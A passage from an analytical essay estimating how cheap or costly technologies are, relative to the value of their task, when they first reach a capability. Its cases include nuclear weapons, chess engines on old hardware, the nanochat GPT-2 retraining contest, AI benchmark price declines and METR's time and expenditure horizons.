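Aircraft had earlier overtaken ships in a similar way. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it had nowhere near the range to cross the Atlantic. By the time a plane could do so, 16 years later, its average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. As in the waiting process described earlier, speed kept improving while range, the last ingredient, was still missing. The overshoot stayed modest because speed grew by only about 9% a year.

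### Nuclear and chemical explosives

The atomic bomb made the most dramatic jump of the ten when measured by explosive power per kilogram. By Grace's figures, the best chemical explosives improved over a thousand years from about half the power of TNT to about twice. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT, or 2,250 times the previous best. That jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, which implies a rate of 0.11% a year. Grace's rounded figures imply 0.14%, and at that rate 7,000 years of progress would multiply explosive power by 16,000. Over such long periods, a small error in the growth rate greatly changes the result.

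The bomb looks much less impressive on cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* bases its estimate on an anecdote that each early bomb cost about $25 million, or $335 million in 2014 dollars. Each bomb had a yield equal to 20,000 tons of TNT, so it cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton, and the equivalent amount of ammonium nitrate about $5,600. The bomb's overshoot was therefore about 0.6 against TNT and 0.3 against ammonium nitrate. Dividing the Manhattan Project's cost among the first nine bombs raises the figure to $111,000 a ton, but most of that was startup costs.

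The comparison leaves out the casing and delivery of conventional bombs. TNT with the same explosive power would have cost about $125 million less than one atomic bomb, but dropping it would have taken 2,000 flights at ten tons each. If each flight cost more than about $63,000 in 2014 dollars, including aircraft lost, the atomic bomb was cheaper. The overshoot could therefore easily have been above 1 for an air force, even though it would have been below 1 for a mining company.

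Knowledge was also the last requirement to be met for nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* argues that the United States tried to build them almost as soon as it realised they were feasible, so they must already have been worth the money by then. The first bombs still weren't cheap per ton of explosive power, because nobody had been mass-producing enriched uranium or plutonium and driving down their cost while the physics was being worked out. The price fell later, and a US plan from 2013 implies about $400 a ton, an overshoot of 26 against TNT, although some of those weapons may have been refurbished old ones.

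### Electronic components

Most historical trends have too few records to show how often advances of different sizes occur. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used much denser data, about 1.74 million product records from two electronics distributors' catalogues. They examined 29 hand-picked capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory. For each capability, they found the level that only the best 1% of each year's products reached, and defined the frontier as the highest such level so far. They counted a year as a substantial advance if the frontier improved by more than 0.1 orders of magnitude (about 1.26-fold), and grouped advances in consecutive years into a single episode.

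Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted one observed year. M'Hamdi and Jeong also looked at 73 three-year windows that began with an advance. On average, 79.3% of the gain over the window, measured in orders of magnitude, came in the first year.

Gains this concentrated can still be small. If a component improves 1.3-fold in one year and then not at all for two, its whole gain comes in the first year, but that step can't take it more than 30% past a threshold. If every step were exactly 1.26-fold, the average margin at crossing would be only 12% under the renewal formula.

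Episodes would also be short if advances were simply rare. In a larger set of 204 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong found advances in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%. If advances happened independently at that rate, 89% of episodes would last a single year. Each window also has to begin with an advance, which favours the first year. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that showing a distinctive stop-and-start process would require comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

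The number of advances at different cutoffs is more useful for estimating overshoot. The 63 episodes include at least 77 years of advance, since 14 lasted two years or more. When M'Hamdi and Jeong raised the cutoff to 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5-fold, only 18 episodes remained, each lasting one year. If the numbers keep falling at that rate, yearly advances become at least 127 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. A component would then overshoot its threshold by more than a factor of ten in fewer than one in a hundred crossings.

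That is a thin tail compared with the waiting example, where an overshoot above ten had a 61% chance. The estimate is a rough extrapolation from two cutoffs and describes improvements to products already on sale. The data contain specifications but no prices, and some gains may have built up over several years that had too few records.

### How unequal the value of innovations is

Heavy tails are much easier to find in the money that innovations earn. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) compared eight datasets and found that the top tenth of innovations captured 48% to 93% of the returns. *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) also estimated a power-law exponent for roughly the most valuable quarter of each dataset.

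| Data | Share of value in the top tenth | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Patents licensed by six US universities | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| German patents | 88% | 0.87 |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 84% | 0.71 |
| Start-up companies, two samples | 59–62% | 0.90–0.97 |
| New drugs, 1970s and 1980s | 48–55% | 1.22–1.36 |

If a power law with an exponent below 1 continued forever, its average would be infinite. It may not continue, because a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average, fits most of the data better. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, agree that the distributions look lognormal overall but argue that the extreme tails are heavier. They estimate a tail exponent of about 0.7 for financial returns and 3 to 5 for the number of citations a patent receives from later patents. With an exponent of 0.7, one in five innovations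 in the tail exceeds ten times the value at which the tail begins. With an exponent of 4, one in 10,000 does. Financial returns and citations are both reasonable measures of an innovation's importance, but they give very different estimates of how common extreme cases are.

Financial value is only a proxy for cost reduction, because it also depends on the size of the market and on how much of the benefit the owner can keep. An invention that takes 1% off $100 billion of steelmaking costs saves $1 billion. One that cuts the price a thousandfold for a product with $1 million in annual sales saves existing buyers less than $1 million a year, although the lower price might attract many new buyers. Inventions could therefore have extremely unequal values even if they all cut costs by the same percentage.

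Some of the inequality also develops long after the invention. Scherer and colleagues followed 53 high-technology companies that first sold shares to the public between 1983 and 1986. Among the 13 most valuable, the exponent fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995, while share prices followed nearly a random walk. As random percentage gains and losses compound, companies that started with similar values can end up far apart. Kortum's estimates for the quality of patented improvements, with an exponent above 10, are probably more relevant to estimating overshoot than any of these financial figures.

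### Selection, missing records and spending

AI Impacts searched for cases of abrupt progress, so it describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* tries to reduce this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. It classifies 12 of them (24%) as having made a big jump. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the share falls to 8%, compared with 32% of the trends in AI Impacts' study. The post's classifications are based mostly on Wikipedia articles, and its list of notable inventions is unlikely to include technologies that arrived far too expensive and never became useful, which makes the typical overshoot look larger than it was.

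Missing records can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts suspects that it doesn't know about the machines in between. The curve chosen to represent past progress can affect the apparent size of a jump just as much. The *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But Royal Navy ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and compared with that curve it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

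The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. Anyone with enough money can build a ship far larger than the trend without making shipping cheaper. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues for separating jumps in technology from jumps in spending, using the example of a secret trillion-dollar AI project at a time when the largest known ones cost about $100 million. The project would have spent 10,000 times as much as its rivals but been less than four years ahead, because computing for AI was growing so fast.

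The effect of extra money on overshoot depends on how it is spent. Spending more on each copy, as with a larger ship, lowers the overshoot unless buyers will pay correspondingly more for the result. Spending more on development, as the Manhattan Project did, can make a technology available years earlier, and the cost of each copy then depends on the method the project finds.

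## What old milestones cost when repeated with newer methods

In May 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It used 480 custom chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Programmers have since found much better methods, so we can estimate how cheaply IBM could have won with them by running a later program at the speed of a 1990s computer.

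The result is an overshoot in hindsight. It differs from overshoot at arrival, which allows only the methods of the day:

overshoot in hindsight = overshoot at arrival × (cost with the old method ÷ cost with the new method)

Both costs use hardware prices at the date of arrival. If a machine arrives with an overshoot of 0.01 and a later method would have needed only a thousandth of the hardware, the overshoot in hindsight is 10.

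### Stockfish at the speed of old computers

In 2020 a researcher who posts as hippke tried this with Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, aiming for Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 on the Elo scale. Deep Blue's rating is unknown because, as AI Impacts points out, winning one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. A player rated d points above an opponent should score on average 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points a game, counting a draw as half a point. This gives a score of 60% for a 70-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead.

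hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), describes the procedure. Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3,302 on a PC where it examined 777,000 positions a second and averaged 22.5 seconds a move, or 17.5 million positions a move. To simulate a slower PC, hippke matched the program against a copy of itself with half as much time and calculated the drop in rating from the score. Repeating this for twelve halvings produced a series of ratings, some of which appear below.

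| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 8.7 million | 3,288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 175 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 335 |

By interpolation, Stockfish reaches Kasparov's level when it examines about 86,000 positions a move. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 article in the magazine BYTE, gives three minutes as the average time for a tournament move. Deep Blue examined about 36 billion positions in that time, about 400,000 times as many, although its chess chips and Stockfish don't use the same amount of computing per position.

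Matching these numbers to old computers is harder. In 2020 hippke concluded from general processor speeds that a 100 MHz 486, a home computer chip from 1994, would have been enough. According to AI Impacts, ordinary PC programs did not pass the best human rating until 2006. The largest gap between Stockfish and the programs of the day was slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in computing.

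In 2021 hippke used measured chess speeds instead and moved the date from 1994 to 1997, which still left a gap of about ten years. But the 1997 date looks too cautious. Judging by the speed hippke gives for a 1999 machine, a good PC of 1997 would have examined about 76,000 positions a second, so Stockfish would have needed little more than one second a move. With three minutes a move, 480 positions a second would be enough. Chess forum member hammerklavier ran Stockfish 6 on real machines and measured about 1,000 positions a second on a 33 MHz 486, a chip from 1990 (*Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*).

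Other estimates of Stockfish's strength on such machines are lower. In *What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*, hammerklavier guessed a rating of 2,500 to 2,600 at 180,000 positions a move, compared with about 3,000 implied by hippke's ladder. On the same forum, Vincent Lejeune (2020) estimated 2,900 to 2,950 for a newer Stockfish on a 75 MHz Pentium, a machine hippke dates to 1995. These figures suggest that the first sufficient PC appeared between 1990 and 1997.

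The rating scale adds uncertainty. Games between versions of one program exaggerate differences in strength. Stockfish 13 was 631 points better than Stockfish 3 in such games, but only 379 points better on a rating list of many engines. If hippke's ladder exaggerates as much, Stockfish needs only about 23,000 positions a move to match Kasparov. The estimate could also be too low, because the 3,302 rating comes from games among engines and it isn't clear where Kasparov would stand on the same list. If he belonged 200 points higher, Stockfish would need about four times as many positions.

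### Fitting programs to larger computers

Some of the progress in chess programs comes from making good use of computers that earlier programmers didn't have, and it wouldn't have helped anyone in 1995. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) proposes an experiment to separate this progress from reductions in the computing needed for the old task. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who wrote it, offered prizes for carrying out the experiment. It would measure how many times less computing a new program needs to match an old one on the old machine, and how many times more computing the old program needs to match the new one on the new machine. The second factor should be larger than the first if programmers have adapted their programs to bigger computers.

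On the old machine, Stockfish 8 could match Fritz, the 1995 world computer chess champion, using about a fiftieth of the computation. This saving from twenty years of progress in chess programming is smaller than the 100- to 1,000-fold saving in hippke's first estimate. Over the same period, faster hardware cut the cost of Fritz's level of play by far more than a thousandfold.

hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes the reverse test, a match between a modern Stockfish and Rebel 6, from a series of programs that had been among the strongest of their time. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the gap was too large to measure. Stockfish 3 (2013) was close enough to compare, and it needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13 (2021), at least in fast games.

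That factor of 32 is five doublings. A good home PC became about eight times faster over those eight years, which adds three more, so better software, including any adaptation, supplied five of the eight doublings in total. Measured in rating points, hippke credits software with 50 to 70% of the gain. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes 49 to 94% of the progress in several fields, including chess, to computing power. Such shares depend heavily on the period and the level of play, because halving Stockfish's speed lowers its rating by 14 points at the top of hippke's ladder and by 335 at the bottom.

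A small match supports the view that much of the software gain is real. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) had a new program on a smartphone play a leading 2006 program on a desktop PC that was about 50 times faster. The smartphone won four games and drew two. Six games are too few to measure the software gain precisely, but they show that eight years of better software outweighed a large hardware advantage.

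A hindsight estimate also depends on which modern program the experimenter chooses, because some play better than others with little computing power. Houdini 3, another strong engine, gained about 172 points when its search grew from 1 million to 4 million positions a move, while Stockfish 8 gained only 63. If Houdini's full-speed rating was 3,200, as hippke assumed, it needed about 390,000 positions a move to reach Kasparov's level, or 4.5 times as many as Stockfish. Stockfish may need fewer because its developers test their changes in very fast games, so they notice whether the program plays well with little time.

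Engines built on neural networks generally do worse on slow machines. In hippke's 2020 test, Leela Chess Zero reached about 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed half the computing to do the same. Memory is also an obstacle, since Stockfish's later neural network takes up about 20 megabytes and Lejeune recalls that a typical 486 had 4 to 8. Another forum member thought a smaller network would fit and might still be the best method for any old computer, but nobody in the discussion had built one.

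### Training GPT-2 again

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's open project *nanochat* (2025) holds a contest to see who can most quickly train a model that beats GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. All entries use the same kind of machine, which has eight H100 chips and rents for about $24 an hour.

Karpathy's figure for the original cost is a reconstruction rather than a bill from OpenAI. Willison (2026) quotes the calculation as 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour, or $43,008. The table compares this with the cost of later runs at $24 an hour. Willison (2025) reported the first of these runs, and Apidog's *train your own chatgpt* gives how long the last one took. RepoPilot dates that last run to 14 March.

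| Date | Hours | Cost | Saving since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 168 | $43,008 | – |
| October 2025 | 12 | $288 | 150-fold |
| January 2026 | 3.04 | $73 | 590-fold |
| Early March 2026 | 2.02 | $48 | 890-fold |
| Mid-March 2026 | 1.65 | $40 | 1,090-fold |

The sevenfold drop in cost after October 2025 came entirely from better methods, since the machine and its hourly price stayed the same. According to Mintlify's copy of the project's documentation, lower-precision arithmetic saved about 4% of the time in one step, and larger batches of text saved 5% in the next. A different set of training data then cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

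The earlier 150-fold saving combines gains from methods and hardware. An H100 is about eight times as fast as one TPU v3 chip, by the makers' peak speeds, and rents for $3 an hour instead of $8, so a dollar buys about 21 times as many operations. If OpenAI used 32 chips at $8 an hour each, better methods would account for a factor of about 50 in the whole 1,090-fold saving. But Google charged $8 for a board of four chips, so OpenAI probably used 32 boards. The total cost would be the same, with hardware accounting for a factor of only about 5 and methods for about 200. With 2026 methods, someone could therefore have trained a model of GPT-2's level on 2019 hardware for roughly $200 to $850.

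Those savings are in training, whereas overshoot concerns the cost of running a copy. The settings of the January run imply a model with roughly 730 million parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.6 billion. It would need about half as much computing per token, so a copy would cost perhaps half as much to run on the same hardware.

The repeat was also an easier task than the original. Karpathy's contestants know the score they have to beat and can stop as soon as they pass it, whereas OpenAI wasn't trying to reach that score as cheaply as possible. The early-March model scored 0.2571 against GPT-2's 0.2565, on a measure that can be noisy, according to the documentation. The $43,000 also excludes OpenAI's research salaries and any failed experiments, which may have cost far more than the final run.

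### Finding the cheap version first

Both cases show that a much cheaper version was possible in principle, but not how much the cheapest possible version would have cost, because someone may still find a better method. They also don't show that anyone could have found the cheaper version before the expensive one.

Some of the saving was foreseeable within two years of the 1997 match. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) described a redesigned chip that would run at least twelve times as fast and might allow a desktop PC to beat the champion. Hsu had considered a faster chip too risky in the limited time before the match, which shows that a project in a hurry can knowingly leave a cheaper design for later.

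The software was harder to find. According to the BYTE article, a leading PC program of 1997 examined 15,000 to 20,000 positions a second, or about 3 million per move at tournament speed. That is over thirty times as many as Stockfish needs on hippke's ladder. Programmers had the hardware and a market for a stronger program, but their programs did not pass the best human rating until 2006. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best PC programs improved steadily from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled only four years of progress and came partly from new hardware. The gap that looks so large in hindsight closed through many small improvements, without a sudden hundredfold drop in the computation needed for good chess.

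Later hardware also helped developers find the better methods. Stockfish's developers play thousands of fast games to test a change. A thousand one-minute games take 17 hours on one modern PC, but would take almost two years on a PC a thousand times slower. Methods that use neural networks depend even more on hardware. KataGo, a Go program, can beat older programs on a single processor core with hardly any search, but training its network took far more computing than running it does. In the GPT-2 contest, an AI agent found the changes behind the mid-March record, and no such agent existed in 2019. CLS (2026), in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system*, reports that the company Recursive has since set another record with automated research.

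Chess may be a misleading guide to other problems. One critic of Christiano's proposal argued that its long, well-measured history makes it a case of unusually slow and steady progress, and that for some problems a single paper has cut the computing needed by 20 orders of magnitude. At the other extreme, the obvious way to add two numbers is already nearly the best, so newer methods would save almost no computing. Christiano replied that he knew of very few enormous savings on problems people already cared about, because the breakthroughs had come before the problems mattered. That would explain why such savings are rare in the record of useful technologies, but it doesn't rule out a large overshoot, because if a breakthrough comes before anyone has built a version that needs a lot of computing, the first working version may already need very little.

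## What AI has cost when it first reached a level of performance

Overshoot can be measured more directly in language models than in old chess computers, because companies charge by the token and testers record how many tokens each test takes. The cost at arrival is the cost of the first model to reach a given score. Later prices for the same score show how quickly overshoot grows.

### The price of a fixed score

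In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) took the cheapest seller's token prices for each model from archived pages of the comparison site Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model needed in Epoch AI's tests. The tests were GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). They had 138 prices for the science test, covering 93 models, but only 21 for the software test.

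To follow the price of a fixed score, they fitted the equation

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

Performance is measured as ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at constant performance. The main estimates exclude any model that was both more expensive and worse than an earlier one, because a buyer would have little reason to choose it.

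| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% range | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Software engineering | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | – | – |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the price decline as 5- to 10-fold a year. The software estimate is much weaker than the other two because its range includes a price increase.

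Part of the decline comes from sellers cutting their profits. Any company can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. Computing hardware prices fell by about 30% a year, and adjusting the open-weight figures for this leaves about a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, which here include better training data and small models that imitate larger ones.

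Prices fell fastest for the highest scores. On the science test, the price of a score in the top band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. A likely reason is that the first model to reach a new score is inefficient, so developers can find many easy ways to cut costs. The top band matters most for overshoot because it contains the most recently reached scores.

Cottier and colleagues (2025) had found much faster price declines, of 10- to 1,000-fold a year at a given level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues give three main reasons for the difference. First, Cottier and colleagues tracked the price of a token, but recent models use more tokens because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a token becomes 50 times cheaper and the model uses ten times as many, the cost of the test falls only fivefold. Second, their data started in 2023,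 when prices may have been falling unusually fast. Third, they had just over a tenth as many models for each test.

### Why the best models keep getting dearer

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen while prices fall because the best models keep reaching higher scores, which take larger models and more reasoning.

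Suppose the record on a test is 60% and a run costs $10. A year later, a 60% score costs $2, and a new model sets a record of 80% at $30 a run. The cost of a 60% score has fallen fivefold and the cost of the record has tripled, so a run at the new record costs 15 times as much as a run at the old one now does. If the cost of the old score had fallen tenfold and the cost of the record had risen 18-fold, the new record would cost 180 times as much.

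According to the fitted equations for the science test, spending ten times as much at any given date raises a score of 50% to about 64%, and a year of progress at constant spending raises it to about 66%. About half of the apparent progress on this test disappears when Gundlach and colleagues hold cost constant, but much less disappears in mathematics and software.

If a capability's threshold cost stayed the same while the cost of the record tripled every year, overshoot at arrival would fall by two-thirds each year. But harder tasks are usually worth more, so the comparison must include what it costs to have a human do each task.

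For short questions, AI can cost far less than that. Among models in the main sample, the median cost of a run on the science test was 8 cents. A person paid $120 an hour who spent ten minutes on each of the 198 questions would cost $3,960. Many of the cheap models scored well below an expert, so 8 cents is not what expert-level answers first cost. But even a model that cost a thousand times as much, or $80 a run, would have had an overshoot of about 50.

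### What an hour of AI work costs

Longer tasks give a much less favourable comparison. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a person would take. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the hourly cost of AI from a METR chart that shows how the time horizon grows with spending. He divides the spending needed to reach a time horizon by its length. On the same chart, human software engineers cost $120 an hour, so overshoot is $120 divided by the AI's hourly cost.

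| Model and task | Cost per hour of human work | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| o3, at its cheapest | $40 | 3 |
| o3, at its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 9 |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | 1 |
| Grok 4, at its cheapest | $0.40 | 300 |
| Grok 4, where extra spending stops helping much | $13 | 9 |

The figures for the longest tasks come closest to measuring overshoot when AI first reaches a level of performance. GPT-5 did 45-minute tasks cheaply, but o3 could already do tasks of that length. Two-hour tasks were beyond o3's time horizon, and GPT-5 cost as much as a person on those tasks.

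Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's. METR had estimated the OpenAI models' costs from the prices of an older model, o1, so the true costs may be several times lower. If o3 cost a third of METR's estimate, its overshoot at the full horizon would be about 1.

A 50% success rate, by contrast, reduces the overshoot. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success and the buyer can recognise a failure for free, a success takes two attempts on average, which halves the overshoot. If the model always fails on the same half of the tasks, the buyer pays for one attempt at every task and then hires a person for the failed half. The AI then saves money only if an attempt costs less than half the human price, so the overshoot is again halved. The reduction is larger if failures are hard to notice or do damage.

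The human price may also be too high. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people who set the task lengths knew much less about the background of each task than a professional doing similar work. If a professional needed only half the time, the threshold cost and the overshoot would both be halved.

More seriously, Ord's method divides a spending limit by a time horizon that depends partly on tasks longer than the horizon itself. Suppose a one-hour task costs a model $20 and a four-hour task costs $80. Raising the limit from $20 to $80 a task lets the model finish some of the four-hour tasks, which might raise its estimated horizon from one hour to two. Dividing $80 by two hours gives $40 an hour, although every task the model completed cost $20 an hour.

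Pricing METR's successful runs individually avoids this problem. For tasks near a recent model's 50% horizon, the tokens cost roughly 3% of what a person would, an overshoot of about 33. This is probably an overestimate, because models are more likely to succeed on cheap tasks. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the overshoot falls to about 17. The plausible overshoot for long software tasks therefore ranges from a few tenths to a few tens, with Ord's figures near the bottom.

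Even an overshoot at the bottom of that range doesn't stay below 1 for long. If the price of a capability falls by a constant factor each year,

years to break-even = ln(1 ÷ overshoot) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price)

An overshoot of 0.34 has to grow 2.9-fold to reach 1, the break-even point. That takes eight months if prices fall fivefold a year and just under six if they fall tenfold. Halving the starting overshoot to allow for failures raises these times to 13 and nine months. At the 31-fold rate for top science scores, an overshoot of 0.34 would reach break-even in under four months. Two years after break-even, the overshoot would be 25 at the fivefold rate and 100 at the tenfold rate.

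These waiting times assume that long software tasks get cheaper at the same rate as science questions and mathematics problems. There are too few data on software tasks to confirm this assumption. If costs fell only because hardware got 30% cheaper each year, closing the same gap would take three years.

### Costs in 2026

In July 2026, METR published a measure that closely fits the definition of overshoot (METR, 2026). An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and the agent achieve the same improvement, so the overshoot at that budget is exactly 1. The agent achieves more than people do on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

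METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over two years, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Interviews with two of the most active contestants suggested that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave each of six agents a budget of about $10,000 and had them start from the March 2026 record.

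The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. People would have charged around $2,500 and $3,750 for the same gains, so dividing by the full $10,000 gives overshoots of about 0.25 and 0.38. The agents did better at lower spending. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300, and the best agent was cheaper than a person below that amount.

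METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found these, spending another $1,000 on the agent achieves little, although a person could still make progress. An agent can therefore have an overshoot above 1 for a small job and below 1 for a larger job of the same kind.

Much of the cost was avoidable. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the spending in most runs, partly because the agents had constant access to expensive hardware. If experiments cost $8,000 of the $10,000 and a better setup halved their cost, Opus 4.8's overshoot at the end of the run would rise from 0.38 to 0.63. But the contest's maintainer judged only about 70% of the best agents' changes good enough to use. METR's estimate of the human cost is also very uncertain.

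These agents were soon out of date. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's next model, Opus 5, doubled Opus 4.8's performance on the Frontier-Bench test at a lower cost per task. If performance means the share of tasks solved, the cost per solved task fell by more than half. Opus 5 also scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8, though an overshoot can't be calculated from scores alone.

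The abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Without a reliable measure of performance, nobody can tell which model first reached a given level or what it cost at the time.

### How much comes from algorithms

Training costs have fallen as well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then fitted

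capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra computing and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. For the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

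That estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50, because k differs between model families. It is fourfold and fivefold a year for the two older Llama families and twentyfold for Llama 3.1.

A sixfold gain in training efficiency is roughly consistent with the threefold reduction in running costs that Gundlach and colleagues found. If models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, their size grows with the square root of training compute. Cutting that compute sixfold therefore makes a model about 2.4 times smaller and each token about 2.4 times cheaper.

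In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year needed under 10²⁶ operations to train. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the disclosure, that the largest Claude models may have used more. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credits much of the recent improvement in capability to better algorithms, not only to more computing.

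At $3 an hour for an H100, 10²⁶ operations cost about $210 million. If the computation needed for training falls sixfold a year, a model of the same ability would cost $35 million one year later at the same hardware prices. Across the full range that Ho and colleagues give, it would cost between $4 million and $210 million.

Kaplan also compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) lists the losses of OpenAI's models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI capability index.

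| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4o but scored far higher. The difference came mainly from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, yet both reasoning models outscored it. A better method therefore achieved more than a better base model did.

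### Why first versions are expensive

When more money buys more performance, whoever is willing to spend the most reaches a new level first. If a developer will pay up to M for one success at a task worth T, the capability arrives when the cost of a success falls to M. The overshoot is then T/M, as it is for hardware-limited arrivals in Sandberg's simulation.

The overshoot for o3 was therefore about 0.001 because OpenAI was willing to spend thousands of dollars on a coloured-grid puzzle that people solve for $5. If nobody had been willing to pay more than $5, the same score would have arrived later, with an overshoot of 1. The delay would have been three to four years if prices fell five- to tenfold a year.

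Spending on each task can't be the whole explanation, because METR's curves show that beyond a certain point, extra money hardly lengthened the tasks o3 could do. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also found nothing in the speedrun with $10,000 each. Those tasks needed a better model. But developers release better models often, so each one tends to be a small step. If a new model appears every four months and prices fall tenfold a year in equal steps, each release cuts the price about 2.2-fold. The renewal formula then gives an average margin at crossing of only about 1.5-fold.

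Together, the two mechanisms explain the low overshoots for long tasks and difficult puzzles fairly well, but they don't imply that every capability will be expensive when AI first reaches it. A model that answers in a few hundred tokens can be far cheaper than an expert as soon as it matches the expert's accuracy, because the expert is paid for several minutes of thought.

Reasoning models are the closest thing in this record to a new kind of breakthrough. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change came roughly when these models appeared. Ho and colleagues find a similar acceleration, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their method also detects an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contain none, so their result needs support from the other evidence.

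Doubling the rate is a large change, but the new method still reached its best early results at enormous cost. It started from existing language models, so it had their size and running costs, and companies could immediately spend more on it. The learning algorithm that Byrnes expects would have none of these features, and there might be no expensive early version to buy.

The AI price record is therefore good evidence about the next language model but weak evidence about a method of that sort. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know what share of new methods have an overshoot above 10, and treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Even if reasoning models count as a clear case of low overshoot, that one case lowers the expected share only from a half to a third.

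## What a large overshoot would do to the economy

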